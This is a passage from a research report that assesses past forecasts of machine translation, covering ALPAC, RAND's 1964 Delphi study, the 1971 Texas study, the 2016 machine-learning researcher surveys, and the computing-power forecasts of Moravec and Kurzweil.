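Hutchins's broadest criticism is that the committee considered only the US government's need for Russian documents. English was already the language of 76% of the papers in one survey of physics abstracts, and American agencies had more translators than they could employ. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. A European company selling machinery in six languages had very different needs. This is a good objection to the advice on funding, but it barely weakens the forecast, because a greater need for translation would not have made the programs any better.

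Hutchins also objects to the sample translations. The committee printed passages on space biology from four recent systems, followed by a dozen sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and invited readers to notice that the older sentences were more readable. In the new samples, guinea pigs came out as "maritime piglets" and cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Hutchins calls the comparison a major flaw, since two of the four systems were still prototypes and all four, unlike the demonstration program, had to translate unprepared text. He is right that it can't show the field had gone backwards. The committee partly agreed, describing the early results as "deceptively encouraging" and giving them little scientific weight. It would have been fairer to leave the old sentences out and explain why they had looked so good.

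The most serious objection is that the committee did not weigh the experience of scientists who wanted a rough translation quickly. It knew of two attempts to give raw machine output to analysts and reported that both had been unsatisfactory. Hutchins (2014) notes that the early systems met many recipients' need for fast information despite their disappointing quality. Bar-Hillel eventually accepted that imperfect output could be useful. According to Slocum (1984), he conceded in 1971 that only users could define high quality, each for their own situation.

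Hutchins does agree that the output was poor, that it did not justify the money spent, and that the committee was right to recommend machine aids for human translators. The West German armed forces had tested one such aid, a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in a text. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors, but only four translators took part. At the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, a program searched past translations for the sentences most similar to a new one and printed them for the translator. The committee expected more from such tools than from automatic translation, which was a reasonable expectation for the next two decades.

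### Did the forecast make itself true?

A forecast that persuades sponsors to stop funding research can bring about the failure it predicts. Hutchins (2001) writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the ALPAC report virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade. The committee put government spending on this research up to 1965 at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks the real figure was closer to $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment, loosely related linguistics and $59,000 for the committee itself.

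Some of the decline came before the report. The CIA's support for Georgetown ended in 1963, and the projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped by 1964. The Air Force's spending fell from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, but the committee was at work by then, and sponsors may have been waiting for its findings. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory ended its own project at about the same time as the report. The project never had more than seven people, according to Szanser (1967), in *Machine Translation*.

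Some American work also continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Toma, Kozlik and Perwin (1972) reported that in 1971 the Air Force paid for a year's work on SYSTRAN, a Russian–English system descended partly from Georgetown's.

Research continued in Europe and Japan, which gives a rough idea of what more money might have achieved. No group there produced unedited translations of professional quality in the following two decades. At a 1989 conference in Japan, the computer scientist Makoto Nagao still described the systems as quite imperfect and hard for ordinary people to use. The cuts therefore probably do not explain why the forecast held for five or ten years. They may have delayed later progress, since a larger American field might have returned to statistical methods sooner. However, the large collections of digital text those methods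 needed were still scarce.

### The warning about scale

The committee had not advised the government to stop paying for research on language, and a letter at the front of the report, dated 27 July 1966, was meant to make that clear. Harvey Brooks wrote it as chair of the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, whose members feared that sponsors would also cut computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Brooks quoted Pierce's request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year to fund this work at four or five centres. That was more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year.

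Pierce wanted large grants because small-scale experiments and miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". The 1954 demonstration is the obvious example of such an experiment. Pierce wrote that researchers could tackle the real problems only "above a certain scale of grammar size, dictionary size ...".

Pierce was explaining where difficulties become visible. He saw computers mainly as tools for testing linguists' theories, and he did not predict that a bigger corpus would itself improve translations. But his warning applies to pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones. The systems the committee examined learned nothing from translated text, so their failures were poor evidence about what a program that learned from a very large corpus could do.

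## Panels and surveys of experts

ALPAC's members read translations, timed editors and questioned the people building systems, but did not forecast a date. In September 1964, five months after ALPAC first met, the RAND Corporation published dated forecasts for dozens of inventions. Its science panel expected automated translators in about 1972.

### RAND's Delphi study of 1964

RAND got these dates from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in several rounds, see the group's answers after each round, and may revise their own. The panellists never meet, so nobody can win an argument by being the loudest or the most senior. In the guide *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016), one of the study's two organisers, recalls that RAND had earlier tried combining the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters, which it could check within 24 hours. The forecasts for machine translation would take years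 to check.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, covering science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND employees and another seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), and mathematicians and logicians (14). The breakdown has no category for linguists or translators.

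The science panel worked in four rounds, about two months apart:

1. The experts listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert divided 100 points of probability among periods such as 1968–72 and 1997–2013. From these points, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave the item a 50% chance, and then took the median of those years.
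3. Gordon and Helmer announced a consensus on ten items and invited anyone who disagreed to explain why. They sent back 17 others, some of them reworded, and asked for reasons from people whose dates were far from the majority's.
4. The experts saw the majority view of each remaining item beside the minority's reasons, and gave new dates.

Two panels estimated when machine translation would arrive. The science panel's item was "automated language translators", while the automation panel's specified "correct grammar". Gordon and Helmer show the results as bars on charts, in order of median date. On the science chart, translators come after new ultra-light building materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975), which fits the usually quoted median of 1972. That year was the boundary between two periods on the questionnaire, so the median may be less precise than it looks. The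 automation panel gave a later date for its grammatical translator, somewhere between 1974 and 1979.

Experts on the same panel usually disagreed a good deal. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x years away. They also found that the year by which experts felt 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they saw an even chance. For a median of 1972, these rules give a middle half from about 1969 to 1977, and 90% confidence by about 1978. The rules are averages over many inventions, so the answers on translation may have been closer together or further apart. 1978 was much too early for anything approaching professional quality.

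#### A date for a vague event

Gordon and Helmer thought that many, perhaps most, of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for the date of things that would develop gradually. Machine translation is a clear example. One panellist complained that people who agreed on every technical point could still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently.

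The medians could also change a lot between rounds. The panel's date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, as the wording and the membership changed. In the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one questionnaire, so they never revised their answers. Gordon warns that a Delphi result does not predict what even a different Delphi panel would say. The two dates for translators illustrate this, although the one that required "correct grammar" also set a stricter standard.

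The science panel's forecast had already come true by the loosest reading, because scientists at Oak Ridge started ordering unedited Russian translations in 1964. It was about 25 years too early if the panel meant a translator that the general public could use, and more than 50 years too early if it meant one as good as a professional. The automation panel's forecast set a clearer standard and did not come true, since the Russian system at Oak Ridge had hardly changed by 1977. Gordon and Helmer also used the panels' answers to describe the world of 1984, in which automatic translating machines improved communication between countries. That happened in the late 1990s, with free translation on the web.

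Later reviews rate the forecast more favourably. Gordon lists automated translation among the forecasts that were "on target". Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), a RAND article, also counts it among the predictions that came true. Neither compares the predicted date with the actual one. Without that comparison, a forecast of any technology that eventually arrives will pass, however early the predicted date was. Gordon was also reviewing his own study, and Bauman was writing for the organisation that published it.

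### The Texas study of 1971

RAND's panellists were mostly generalists, but a study at the University of Texas suggests that their mistake did not come from not knowing the field. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center in New York State paid for the study to find out whether FAHQT was a reasonable long-term goal. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, by Lehmann and Stachowitz, drew on 20 consultants from universities and research centres in the United States and abroad. The participants included Bar-Hillel and Michael Zarechnak, who directed the Russian translation service at Oak Ridge.

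RAND's organisers had asked dissenters for their reasons and shown those reasons to everyone. Lehmann and Stachowitz instead sent participants a draft without its conclusions and recommendations, asked for comments, and added the comments unless they "did not seem in keeping with the general conclusions" of the others. They reported few strikingly different points of view, yet their abstract describes the individual papers as reflecting a wide range of opinions on the prospects for FAHQT. The main text therefore probably makes the group look more united than it was. Texas was also developing a translation system, which gave Lehmann and Stachowitz a reason to favour further research.

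#### Hardware solved, language unsolved

The study's clearest finding was that computer hardware was "no longer considered a crucial problem", as Zbigniew Pankowicz, the Air Force engineer responsible for the project, put it. A few years earlier, the Texas group's IBM 7040 had sometimes run all night to translate a few sentences. Its fast memory had room only for the main grammar rules, so the program had to search for words on tape. By 1971 a computer could retrieve a word as quickly as it had retrieved a major grammar rule ten years before, and Pankowicz expected further improvement from holographic memories. Programming had advanced too. Martin Kay, a specialist in translation software, said in the study that the real problems were "in linguistics".

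All the participants agreed that language was the main remaining problem. The study explains why with two English sentences, "He is easy to please" and "He is eager to please". They look alike, but in the first someone else pleases him, and in the second he pleases someone else. A program that analyses only the visible order of the words will treat *he* as the one who pleases in both. Linguists called the hidden arrangement of who does what to whom the deep structure, and according to the study, a translation program somehow had to recover it.

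Linguists of the day had rules, called transformations, that turned deep structures into ordinary sentences. A translation program had to derive the deep structures from the sentences. Researchers had tried running such rules in reverse almost ten years earlier, but the program produced too many deep structures for each sentence, including wrong ones. Lehmann and Stachowitz hoped to remove the wrong ones by describing every word much more precisely. For instance, the dictionary could mark *easy* as a word that allows "he is easy to please" to be rewritten as "it is easy to please him". They admitted this would be a huge task. Existing dictionaries were inadequate in every language, and most specialists considered even the fullest grammar of English premature.

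The study was thus a task decomposition, dividing translation into five levels of information, from the lexical (the meanings of words) to the pragmatic (the situation in which someone uses them). It judged computing power to be sufficient, and all its recommendations were for linguistic research. This was a sensible plan for improving the programs of 1971, but it misjudged what better translation would require. Neural systems later did without the detailed word descriptions that the Texas group wanted, but needed far more computing power than any machine of 1971 could supply. Dostert had made a similar mistake about the IBM 701.

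#### Five years, or ten

According to Pankowicz, the study recommended more money because "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". He adds that a Soviet study had reached a very similar conclusion. Garvin reportedly estimated five to ten years, and the Soviet authors estimated five.

These dates are hard to score because the study loosened its definition of high quality. It began with Bar-Hillel's definition but ended by finding, as he now conceded, that quality depended on who would use a translation and why. Scientists at Euratom always chose a machine translation overnight over a human one within two weeks, which was good evidence for this view. But if the test is whether users are satisfied, machine translation had succeeded before the study began, so the study had no future date to predict.

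The forecasts failed by Bar-Hillel's original standard. The Soviet date was 1976, and Garvin's range ended in 1981. Hutchins (1978) wrote that researchers had already given up FAHQT as unfeasible and turned to more modest goals. Programs first matched ordinary professional work in 2024 or 2025, more than forty years after Garvin's range ended.

Bar-Hillel was more careful. He reportedly put the quality of machine output at 35 to 40% and expected it to rise by 15% in five years. That would mean 50 to 55% by 1976 if he meant percentage points, or 40 to 46% if he meant a relative gain. Either way, he expected machines to stay far below the average human translator, whose work he counted as 100%, and he was right. The exact figures can't be tested without a way to measure quality as a percentage. When he wrote about the 80% fallacy, Bar-Hillel had warned against extrapolating such a gain, which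 at 15 points every five years would reach 100% in the early 1990s.

Kay was also doubtful. He proposed a system in which the computer would pass difficult decisions to people, most of whom would need to know only one of the two languages. Lehmann and Stachowitz described this as a second choice, made in despair of achieving machine translation, and thought it would cost more.

### The machine-learning surveys

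The next large survey to include a date for machine translation produced a much better forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. They asked about 32 specific tasks but showed each respondent only a few, so each median is based on a few dozen answers at most.

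Three of the tasks involved translation:

| What the machine must do | Median wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent bilingual with no skill in translation, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 8 years | 2024 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 10 years | 2026 |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document that exists in both languages | 16.6 years | About 2033 |

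The first task is the amateur milestone. Its question is much clearer than RAND's because it specifies whom the machine has to equal, on which texts and in which languages, and it lists Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages that count. For widely translated languages, machines reached this milestone between 2018 and 2025, so the median forecast, 2024, was at most six years too late or one year too early. The main doubt is whether machines met the standard on "most kinds of text", because the best public tests leave out law, medicine and other specialist writing.

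As in 1954, a bolder version of the forecast soon spread. Grace and colleagues wrote in their abstract that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, although they had asked respondents only about AI matching an untrained bilingual. The bolder version was also nearly right, since programs started to beat commissioned professionals in some language pairs in 2024 and 2025.

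Levermore scored the survey in early 2023 and found that its other forecasts had also held up fairly well. By the median dates, nine of the tasks should have been feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the experts did only modestly better than that. But as a group, their dates were neither far too early nor far too late, since the score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29).

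Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 people replied to the 2023 survey. By then the best programs had reached the amateur milestone or were very close to it. Respondents who gave a date in those years were mostly judging existing systems, so their answers are a much weaker test of forecasting than the 2016 answer.

### Why 2016 went better than 1964

The table compares the dated forecasts from all these groups. For the two forecasts from 1971, it uses Bar-Hillel's original standard.

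| Made in | Forecasters | Target | Predicted | Years ahead | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | RAND science panel | Automated translators | About 1972 | 8 | Late 1990s for the public |
| 1964 | RAND automation panel | Correct grammar | 1974–1979 | 10–15 | Not by 1979 |
| 1971 | Soviet authors | High-quality translation | 1976 | 5 | 2024–2025 |
| 1971 | Garvin | High-quality translation | 1976–1981 | 5–10 | 2024–2025 |
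| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Amateur milestone | 2024 | 8 | 2018–2025 |

A shorter time frame can't explain why the researchers of 2016 did better. They looked eight years ahead, as did RAND's science panel, and the Soviet authors looked only five years ahead but missed by almost half a century. Mullins, in a study for the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, set out to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years in advance, partly to see whether the time frame affects accuracy.

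The similar waits suggest that the group that was right may have known no more than the others. If experts in every decade say that good translation is five to ten years away, one group will eventually be right. Dostert's "five, perhaps three years" fits this pattern. The 2016 survey offers some evidence against this explanation, since its respondents gave very different waits for different tasks, and Levermore's check suggests that those waits were informative. However, RAND's panels also gave very different dates for different inventions, and their translation forecasts were still wrong.

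These groups also answered different questions, so the table does not show a single expected date moving back. Asking experts the same question repeatedly would better test whether the date moves back as time passes. Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys that include translation since 1971, and the forecasting site Metaculus has a question where users can update their forecasts of translation accuracy. Either series could provide this test if its wording stays the same, but the table scores neither.

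Clearer wording helped in 2016, mainly by making the forecast possible to score. It is less certain that it made the experts more accurate. RAND's automation panel was first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with the middle half between 1985 and 2025. After they explained that "understand" meant only responding to printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. The clearer question brought the experts' answers closer together, but no computer could do this in 1990.

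The most convincing explanation is that the systems of 2016 were already close to the goal. ALPAC's raters had found every machine translation clearly worse than every human one, but in Google's 2016 tests, neural translations of isolated sentences scored almost as high as human ones. The researchers of 2016 therefore had to estimate how long it would take to improve a working method, while the experts of 1964 and 1971 were unknowingly predicting when someone would replace the methods they knew.

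Knowing the right field may also have helped the researchers of 2016. They worked on neural networks, which were about to overtake every other approach. The Texas consultants knew far more about translation than most machine-learning researchers do, but what they knew was grammar and dictionaries. It is much easier to recognise the right field afterwards. In 1971 a sponsor looking for the best-informed people would have chosen linguists, as the Air Force did.

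The two other translation tasks from 2016 could help separate these explanations. The same researchers forecast dates for them, and the questions were about as specific, but existing systems were much further from doing either task. If those dates also prove accurate, being close to the goal matters less to a forecast's accuracy than it seems. The forecast date for the task using subtitled films was 2026. Scoring that forecast properly would take an experiment in which a program learns a language from films alone. Today's largest models are unsuitable because they were already trained on text in most written languages.

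## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

The Texas consultants of 1971 thought that computers were already powerful enough to translate well. But at about the same time Hans Moravec, a robotics student at Stanford University, concluded that AI as a whole needed enormously faster machines. He was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of camera images, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time, though vision is only part of what the brain does.

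This view was unpopular. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, jokingly estimated at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec (1976) had argued the opposite in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply kept among McCarthy's computer files, doubts that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Translation can help settle this dispute because machines now translate many language pairs at professional quality, and the amount of computing used for one important step is on record.

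### From the retina to a date

Moravec estimated the brain's processing power, extended the trend in the price of computing, and read off the year in which the two met. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps in detail:

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
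2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion (10^9), instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.
4. A machine with human abilities makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person, which Moravec put at about $1,000. On the price trend, a computer that cheap would reach 10^14 in the 2020s.

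The third step is the weakest. Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume, but in the same paper he puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure of one billion by 1,000 instead of 100,000 and give an anchor of 10^12, a hundred times lower.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

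The estimates changed a good deal over 25 years, as Moravec himself recounts:

| When | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing billions | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer built with a weapons laboratory's effort | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

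The expected date moved by 46 years, mostly because Moravec kept lowering the price he thought anyone would pay. The first two forecasts are untested because they depended on a huge research programme that no government started. The last two have almost the same date because new data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than before, which offset the larger anchor and the lower price.

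The 2004 account differs slightly from Moravec's original forecast. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. The first prediction came true by 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The second came true around 2017, when a graphics card costing about $700 passed 10^13, though only on parallel arithmetic. Moravec's hardware forecasts were therefore good, and if anything too cautious.

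None of this gives a date for translation. The 1998 paper mentions the early Russian–English projects and notes that computers had recently begun to "even translate languages", but does not forecast translation's further progress. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. A reader could infer that such robots would translate, but that gives only a latest date, which has not yet arrived.

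### Kurzweil's translating telephone

Ray Kurzweil explicitly forecast machine translation several times. He founded companies that made speech-recognition software and reading machines for blind people, and began collecting data on technology trends to decide when to launch his products. His main thesis, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that the price and capacity of information technology improve exponentially and predictably. His *Chronology*, part of a 1990 book, reported that computing power per unit of cost had doubled every 18 to 24 months for 40 years. It also forecast translating telephones, which would let two people talk without sharing a language, for the "Early 2000s".

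A year later, Kurzweil (1991) gave a more detailed version in *Machine Intelligence*, a magazine column written as if looking back from 2020. In it, engineers demonstrate the first effective translating telephones in the late 1990s, and telephone companies begin to offer them at the start of the new century. Translation works best between English and Japanese, and next best between pairs of European languages. By 2020 people use translating telephones routinely, though still in a limited number of languages, and almost everyone wears eyeglasses that also translate.

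*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast that in 2009 translating telephone technology would be "commonly used for many language pairs". *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted real-time translation for 2010, "essentially subtitles on the world".

None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much computing power a translating telephone would need. Without that estimate, the hardware trend can't be used to calculate a date, so the forecasts are closer to the informed guesses of a man who built speech software than to predictions derived from computing power.

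#### When live speech translation arrived

For most of this period, a speech translator ran three programs in a row. The first turned speech into text, the second translated the text, and the third read the translation aloud. The first program's mistakes carried through to the others. If it recognised 95% of words correctly and its errors were independent, only about 60% of ten-word sentences would reach the translation program without a mistake.

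Researchers in Kyoto, Pittsburgh and Munich held a translated call in January 1993, restricted to registering for a conference. That was earlier than Kurzweil's column expected for a demonstration, although the topic was very narrow. Products took much longer:

- October 2009: Jibbigo, a phone app, translated speech between English and Spanish for people sharing one device.
- November 2012: the Japanese operator NTT Docomo began translating telephone calls between Japanese and English, Mandarin or Korean.
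- December 2014: Microsoft opened a trial of translated Skype calls between English and Spanish.
- January 2024: Samsung built translation of ordinary phone calls into its Galaxy S24, in 13 languages.
- September 2025: Apple added live translation to its AirPods earphones, at first in five languages.
- December 2025: Google began testing live translation through any headphones, in more than 70 languages.

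Usable live speech translation can reasonably be dated to 2012 to 2014 if both speakers are patient and keep to simple subjects, and to 2024 to 2025 if it must be a feature that ordinary phone owners can turn on during a call. The product launches show that the technology was available, but not that it was as good as a professional interpreter.

#### The score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked the 2009 forecast "essentially correct", a category for predictions he expected to come true within a couple of years. He pointed to Jibbigo, which had become the top iPhone app in Japan days after its launch there, and to English-Arabic translation software for laptops that IBM had supplied to the US military in 2006. He argued that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous. The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving* also reports this defence.

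Kurzweil's forecast was wrong as originally worded, because a handful of new apps, each covering a few languages, is not common use for many language pairs. Kurzweil conceded the point in a 2011 interview, HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, saying "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet even though the application exists." The interviewer gave the forecast's date as 2019, but it appears in the book's predictions for 2009. Kling (2017), in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, thought the technology was only then emerging.

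| Made | Forecast | Predicted | Happened | Too early by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Translating telephones connect two speakers | Early 2000s | 2012 | About 8 years |
| 1991 | Telephone companies offer the service | About 2001 | 2012 | About 11 years |
| 1999 | Common use for many language pairs | 2009 | 2017–2025 | 8–16 years |
| 2005 | Real-time translation, like subtitles | 2010 | 2010 for printed signs, 2025 for speech shown in glasses | 0–15 years |

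The 2005 forecast is the hardest to score because "we'll have" doesn't specify how many people will use the technology or how well it will work. Word Lens, a phone app released in December 2010, replaced English or Spanish words seen through the camera with a translation, which fits "subtitles" quite literally. If Kurzweil meant that people would read translated speech while looking at the speaker, the display glasses that Meta began selling in 2025 are a better match.

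In his 1991 column, Kurzweil also underestimated how many languages machine translation would cover in 2020. He expected only a few, but Google Translate covered more than 100 by then. He expected English–Japanese to work best, but it is one of the pairs in which human translators still beat the best program in 2025.

Kurzweil defends his near misses by saying that his critics expected a delay of decades or centuries, so being a few years off still supports his view of the future. That is a fair reply to someone who said his predictions would never come true. But he also writes that he makes forecasts to time his own projects, and that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. A company that launched a translating telephone in 2002 would have failed for that reason.

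How impressive the forecasts were also depends on what other people knew at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that a 1990 forecast of networked computers for everyday tasks looks less remarkable given that France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981. Similarly, a Japanese laboratory had been set up in 1986 to build a translating telephone, so predicting in 1990 that someone would eventually make one took little foresight.

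### Human-level translation by 2029

Kurzweil's most successful translation forecast is from the 2011 interview. HuffPost reports his view that machines would reach human levels of translation quality by 2029, though the wording is the interviewer's. Kurzweil was not promising perfection, since he added that even the best translators cannot fully translate literature.

Programs matched commissioned professional translations of whole documents in many language pairs in 2024 or 2025. By that standard, the forecast was four or five years too late, a small error for a date 18 years away. If "human levels" includes contracts, published novels and languages such as Icelandic, the forecast could still prove right or wrong, because its deadline has not passed. Either way, it was far more accurate than the experts' 1971 promise of five or ten years.

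It is less clear that computing power deserves the credit. Kurzweil had long expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He considered command of language the epitome of human intelligence and called translation "the most high-level type of work one can imagine", so he gave translation the same date as human-level AI. His translation forecast is therefore based on computing power only if his 2029 date for human-level AI is.

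His figures for that are loose. Kurzweil, in *The virtual book revisited*, a column from February 1993, explains how he had arrived at an earlier date for hardware alone. A Ricoh neural computer could simulate 128 million connections per second, and he estimated that the brain was 150 million times faster. He predicted that computers would close this gap by 2019. The arithmetic can be checked:

- A factor of 150 million is about 27 doublings.
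- From 1992 to 2019 is 27 years, so the forecast needs one doubling a year.
- The same column says that computers double in capability every 18 months, which would take about 41 years and give 2033.
- At one doubling every 24 months, the date would be 2046 or 2047.

Kurzweil did not explain why he used a faster rate than the one he quoted. In a later interview with Science Friday, he said he had estimated that human abilities would require about a trillion calculations per second, and that this would come in 2029. The 1993 column implies about 2 × 10^16 connections per second, some 20,000 times more. The two figures could agree if he meant a trillion per dollar, but he did not say so. Since he kept the date while giving such different figures for the computing power required, the date probably does not depend much on any of them. Under this report's rule for sorting forecasts, it is therefore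 largely expert intuition.

### Was computing power what was missing?

A forecast based on computing power can be right by luck. The method is trustworthy only if a shortage of computing power actually limited machine translation.

IBM's researchers thought computers had become powerful enough for statistical translation. In their first full paper on the subject, in 1990, Brown and colleagues argued that Weaver's statistical idea had failed in the 1950s because computers were too weak and too little text was machine-readable. Computers, they wrote, had since become about 100,000 times faster. They had collected some three million pairs of matching sentences from the French and English records of the Canadian parliament, but estimated one of their first translation models from only 40,000 of them, which suggests that they were still short of computing power.

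The neural translators of 1997 are even better evidence. Two pairs of Spanish researchers (Castaño and Casacuberta, and Forcada and Ñeco) built networks that read a sentence in one language, turned it into a list of numbers, and produced a sentence in another language from that list. The neural systems of 2014 worked in much the same way, but the 1997 networks handled only small artificial tasks. Philipp Koehn, who wrote a standard textbook on neural translation, judges that they needed far more computing power than was available, and says researchers dropped the idea for almost two decades. When a team at Google returned to it in 2014, training one network took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

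Moravec similarly argues that AI in general seemed to stagnate for thirty years because the computers it ran on got no faster. Between 1960 and 1990, ordinary computers became 100,000 times more powerful for the money, but AI laboratories got smaller budgets and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998.

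One good objection to forecasting machine translation from computing power is that more speed alone does not improve a translation, as Bar-Hillel noted in 1962. Researchers first had to invent programs that learn.

Those programs also needed text to learn from, as Kurzweil recognized. In 2011 he praised the work of Franz Och, who led the development of Google Translate, for using "the power of data", and expected quality to rise as the databases grew. Google's 2017 Transformer learned English–French translation from 36 million sentence pairs. In 1971 no collection of machine-readable translations came close to that size, so even a fast enough computer would have had too little text to learn from. Since text and computing power grew together, the history of translation can't show exactly how much each contributed.

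New methods sometimes improved translation while using less computing power. According to the Transformer paper, the smaller Transformer model scored 27.3 BLEU from English to German after 3.3 × 10^18 operations of training. Google's previous neural system had scored 24.6 after 2.3 × 10^19. The Transformer did better with about a seventh of the computing, a gain that would have taken four to six years from cheaper hardware alone.

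### One training run on seven computers

The larger version of the 2017 Transformer makes it possible to put numbers on the dispute. Google trained it for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, and estimated that each could sustain 9.5 × 10^12 operations per second:

3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^19 operations

The IBM 701 used in the 1954 demonstration could do about 2,000 multiplications per second. At that rate, the training run would take 1.15 × 10^16 seconds, or about 364 million years. Roughly half the operations are additions, however, which the 701 did about eight times faster, and allowing for that reduces the time to about 205 million years. Memory would have been just as great a problem, because the network has 213 million parameters and the 701's drums had 8,192 storage locations.

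The table repeats the calculation for later machines, using Moravec's figures for every machine between the 701 and Google's. The calculation counts one instruction as one operation and assumes that each machine runs at full speed, so the times are minimums.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 701, 1954 | 2 × 10^3 | 364 million years |
| Typical AI computer, 1960–1990 | 10^6 | 730,000 years |
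| Supercomputer, 1990 | 10^9 | 730 years |
| AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 5 × 10^8 | 1,460 years |
| Supercomputer, 1998 | 10^12 | 9 months |
| Virginia Tech cluster, 2004 | 10^13 | 27 days |
| Google's eight processors, 2017 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 3.5 days |

Moravec was right about the period up to 1990. No program could have carried out this training run on the computers of 1976, so McCarthy's side was wrong to think those machines needed only better programming, at least if the program had to learn translation this way. The table also shows why the neural translators of 1997 remained toy systems. Their builders had ordinary research computers, on which training a full-scale version would have taken more than a thousand years.

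After about 2004, the table supports McCarthy's side. A university had a machine that could in principle have finished the run in a month, or in nine months at a tenth of full speed. If the machine's six-million-dollar price is spread over a four-year working life, a month's use costs roughly $125,000, which a government translation programme could easily have paid. Nobody knew what to run, so the run did not happen for another thirteen years.

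But cheaper computing probably shortened that wait. Researchers find a design like the Transformer by trying hundreds of variations, most of which fail, and they can only do that when each attempt costs little. By 2017 a small team could test an idea in days on a single machine. So too little computing power ruled out an early success, and more of it later sped up the search for better methods, but computing power did not determine when the search would succeed.

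#### Running a translator is much cheaper than training it

Moravec's anchor is an estimate of the speed a machine needs to behave like a person. Running the trained Transformer takes very roughly two operations per parameter for each word, or about 400 million operations a word. A supercomputer of 1990 could therefore have produced about two words a second, faster than most translators type, although it ran at a hundred-thousandth of the speed Moravec estimated for a brain.

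The 2017 network did not fully match professionals, but the comparison still shows that matching a whole brain's computing power was the wrong requirement for this one skill. Training the network took much more computing than running it. Moravec anticipated this division in 1998, when he suggested that supercomputers at the factory might process large training sets and pass the results to much weaker machines, but he did not estimate how much computing the training would take.

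### How far a wrong anchor moves the date

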